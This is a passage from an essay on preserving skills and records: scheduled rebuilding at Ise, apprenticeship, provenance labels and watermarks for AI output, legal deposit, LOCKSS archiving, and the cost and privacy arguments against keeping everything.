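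Ise Jingu is rebuilt every twenty years, so a carpenter who starts at 20 can learn during one rebuilding, do skilled work at the next and teach at the one after that. Visit Mie's *Understanding true “sustainability” as demonstrated by Ise Jingu’s 2000-year-old traditions* mentions a theory that the interval was chosen for this reason. Another theory is that it matches how long stored rice keeps. Foresters also grow cypress for future rebuildings, which protects the supply of the right material. The makers of Damascus steel seem to have lost their supply.

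The Associated Press says the shrine at Ise has been rebuilt every two decades for 1,300 years, but there was a long break. The inner shrine was not fully rebuilt between 1462 and 1585, during Japan's civil wars, and by the end nobody who had worked on the previous rebuilding was still alive. Builders could start again because Japan still had plenty of carpenters and the shrine had old written descriptions. Ise is good evidence that regular practice can sustain a skill, but it also shows that the schedule depends on peace and money. There is no similar shrine without a schedule to compare it with.

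In a 2019 trial of scheduled practice, Anderson, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned hospital nurses to practise CPR every month or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, more than half of those who practised monthly performed CPR excellently, compared with about one in seven of those who practised once a year. The trial covered one short physical skill, so it doesn't show how often a carpenter or surgeon needs to practise.

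Apprenticeship is the best protection for knowledge that people can't fully write down. The knot experiments support this, as do cases such as the Polar Inuit, who relearned kayak-making from migrants. Apprenticeship fails when nobody wants to join the trade, or when the last master dies before the apprentice is ready.

Organisations can also test their instructions while experts are still available. Newcomers try to do the job using only the documents, while someone films them and notes every point where they need help. The experts then add what was missing. This exercise might reveal that a wire has to be short, as in the British laser laboratories. It could reveal an unknown impurity only if the newcomers also had to use fresh materials from a different supplier. We can only infer the exercise's value from such failures, since nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves skills for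 decades.

Some organisations already keep an old skill as a backup. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. People who use AI could keep their skills in the same way by regularly doing some of their work without it. The studies of colonoscopy don't show how much unaided work would be enough.

### Protecting the record from AI's mistakes

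The measures for AI have very different kinds of support.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original human text | Model collapse | Training experiments | A model may still miss rare documents |
| Label where files came from | Readers mistaking AI output or guesses for original evidence | Technical tests and early public use | Labels are easy to remove |
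| Cite sources in answers | Claims that nobody can check | Reviews of AI answers | Sources may not support the answer |
| Use several independently trained models | Errors and gaps that one model would spread everywhere | Small training experiments | Models trained on the same text share gaps |
| Separate archiving rights from training rights | Publishers blocking archives to keep out AI companies | Mostly history | Archives need to enforce the difference |

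Content Credentials is the leading provenance standard for images and video. A camera or program attaches a record of how it made or edited a file, then signs the record with a secret key. The signature covers a code calculated from the file, so software can detect later changes to the file or the record.

In practice, the record often gets lost. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. A signature can also be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make one camera sign an image taken by another.

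Plain text is harder to label because a label stored in a file is lost when people copy only the text. Google's SynthID slightly changes a model's choice of words to leave a statistical pattern. In a test on nearly 20 million chatbot answers, users rated marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, and text without it could still have come from another company's model.

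Digital signatures may be unsuitable for very long periods. Maniatis and colleagues designed LOCKSS to work without long-term secret keys, because people tend to lose or leak them over decades. Dated copies in many libraries were the older way to prove what a publisher said, since anyone who wanted to change the text had to find and alter every copy. Independent, dated copies of web pages would give historians similar evidence. Pages saved before 2022 are especially useful because little of their text came from AI.

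Citations help only if the source supports the claim and readers check the source. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a review of about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Newer systems may do better, but readers rarely open the sources. A 2025 Pew Research Center study found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

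AI companies could at least make their citations last by linking to a dated copy of the page as well as the live one. Wikipedia has shown that this can work on a large scale, using a program called InternetArchiveBot that finds dead links in articles and has added archived copies for millions of them.

### Legal deposit and the right to archive

Legal deposit ensures that someone besides the publisher keeps a copy of a published work. In 1537 Francis I of France ordered printers and booksellers to give his library a copy of each new book, and many countries later passed similar laws.

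The survival of early American films shows how much deposit can help. Before 1912, US copyright law had no category for films, so producers registered them as photographs by depositing long rolls of paper printed with every frame. The paper lasted better than the film, and more than 3,000 films survive on it at the Library of Congress, many of them only in that form. Deposit helps only if the library keeps the copy, and once producers could register films directly, the library returned most of the flammable prints to them because it had nowhere safe to store them.

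Libraries need a legal right to copy online publications, since there may be no physical object for publishers to deliver. Since 2013, British law has allowed the country's legal deposit libraries to copy British websites without asking each owner. In most cases, readers can see the copies only inside the libraries, and only one person in each library can view a particular item at a time. These limits protect publishers' sales but make the collection much less useful.

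The law can treat AI training separately from copying for preservation. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets libraries and museums copy works in their permanent collections to preserve them. Another article lets copyright owners forbid commercial text and data mining, which can include AI training. The right to preserve applies only to works already in a collection, so it doesn't settle whether an archive may collect a newspaper's website.

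Publishers can also give archives permission directly. The journal publisher PLOS (2026) posts a short notice allowing LOCKSS and CLOCKSS to collect, preserve and serve its articles. PLOS already lets anyone reuse its articles, but a newspaper could grant the same archiving permission while refusing AI training. Combining this permission with a delay before articles open to the public might help settle the dispute between news publishers and the Internet Archive, though nobody has tested it on that scale.

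Deposit laws can fail in court, too. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that the government couldn't demand printed copies from Valancourt Books, a small publisher in Virginia, without compensation. A national collection is also under one government's control, so some copies should be kept in other countries.

### The case against keeping everything

Storage is cheap compared with maintaining it. In 2003 Maniatis and colleagues calculated that the hardware for a LOCKSS library cost less than $5 for each year's issues of a very large journal. Paying staff for decades is much harder. Reich said in the lecture with Rosenthal that libraries would rather spend money on today's readers than on future ones. Publishers provide 70% of CLOCKSS's income.

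Landsman calls the result a "save/discard dilemma" in *DNA Data Storage Alliance 2025 Review and 2026 Plans*, because organisations want to keep more than they can afford. The problem is real, although he represents companies that hope to sell a solution.

A record's present usefulness is a bad guide to whether to discard it, because archivists can't always foresee later uses. Baker and colleagues give the example of eclipses that Chinese astronomers recorded on bones and turtle shells in the twelfth century BC. About 3,200 years later, researchers used the records to work out how much the Earth's rotation had slowed, and from that how easily the rock of its mantle flows.

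A library that can't keep everything could save the rare works it knows about and a random sample of the rest. From a random sample of 10,000 web pages, it could estimate the share of the web's pages that contain AI text to within about 1 percentage point, however large the web is. Random sampling also avoids preserving only what people admire now. But it would miss nearly all rare pages, so the library would still need to look for them separately.

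Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because some records can be used to harm people. In March 1943, the Dutch resistance burned part of Amsterdam's population register, which the German occupiers were using to find Jews and detect forged papers. A central office in The Hague held duplicate identity records, and British aircraft bombed that office in 1944. The duplicates made the records harder to destroy, which put the people listed in them at greater risk.

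LOCKSS is designed to make deletion difficult, so libraries should decide what is too private before they distribute copies. They can leave out names or keep records closed for a fixed time. The United States keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years and opened the 1950 returns in 2022.

Libraries could also store only encrypted copies, so that destroying every copy of the key would make them all unreadable. Losing the key by accident would have the same effect, so Altman and Landau recommend keeping at least four copies of it, away from the data, and checking them every month. Encryption is less suitable for records that must stay secret for a century, because the key could leak.

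Forgetting also lets people recover from their mistakes. In his 2009 book *Delete*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that digital memory ties people to what they once did, and he proposed expiry dates for personal data. AI makes his concern more serious because searching a local archive, which used to take days, may soon take seconds.

People can often get the benefits of forgetting without destroying the record. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish man could have Google remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name. The newspaper kept the notices, so a historian can still find them, but an employer who looks him up probably won't. Removing links works less well if somebody has already trained an AI model on the page, because it doesn't remove what the model learned.

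Where deletion is justified, it should be hard to do secretly. More than a thousand American libraries receive government publications through FDLP, the Federal Depository Library Program. In 2026 the Marine Corps wanted them to withdraw some historic military registers, and the program had to publish a notice asking them to do so. An official who deletes a file from a government website needn't tell anyone. Since 2008, libraries have therefore used LOCKSS to keep their own copies of the government's online publications, and more than 30 now take part, according to Free Government Information's *Happy 16th Birthday to the LOCKSS-USDOCS network!*
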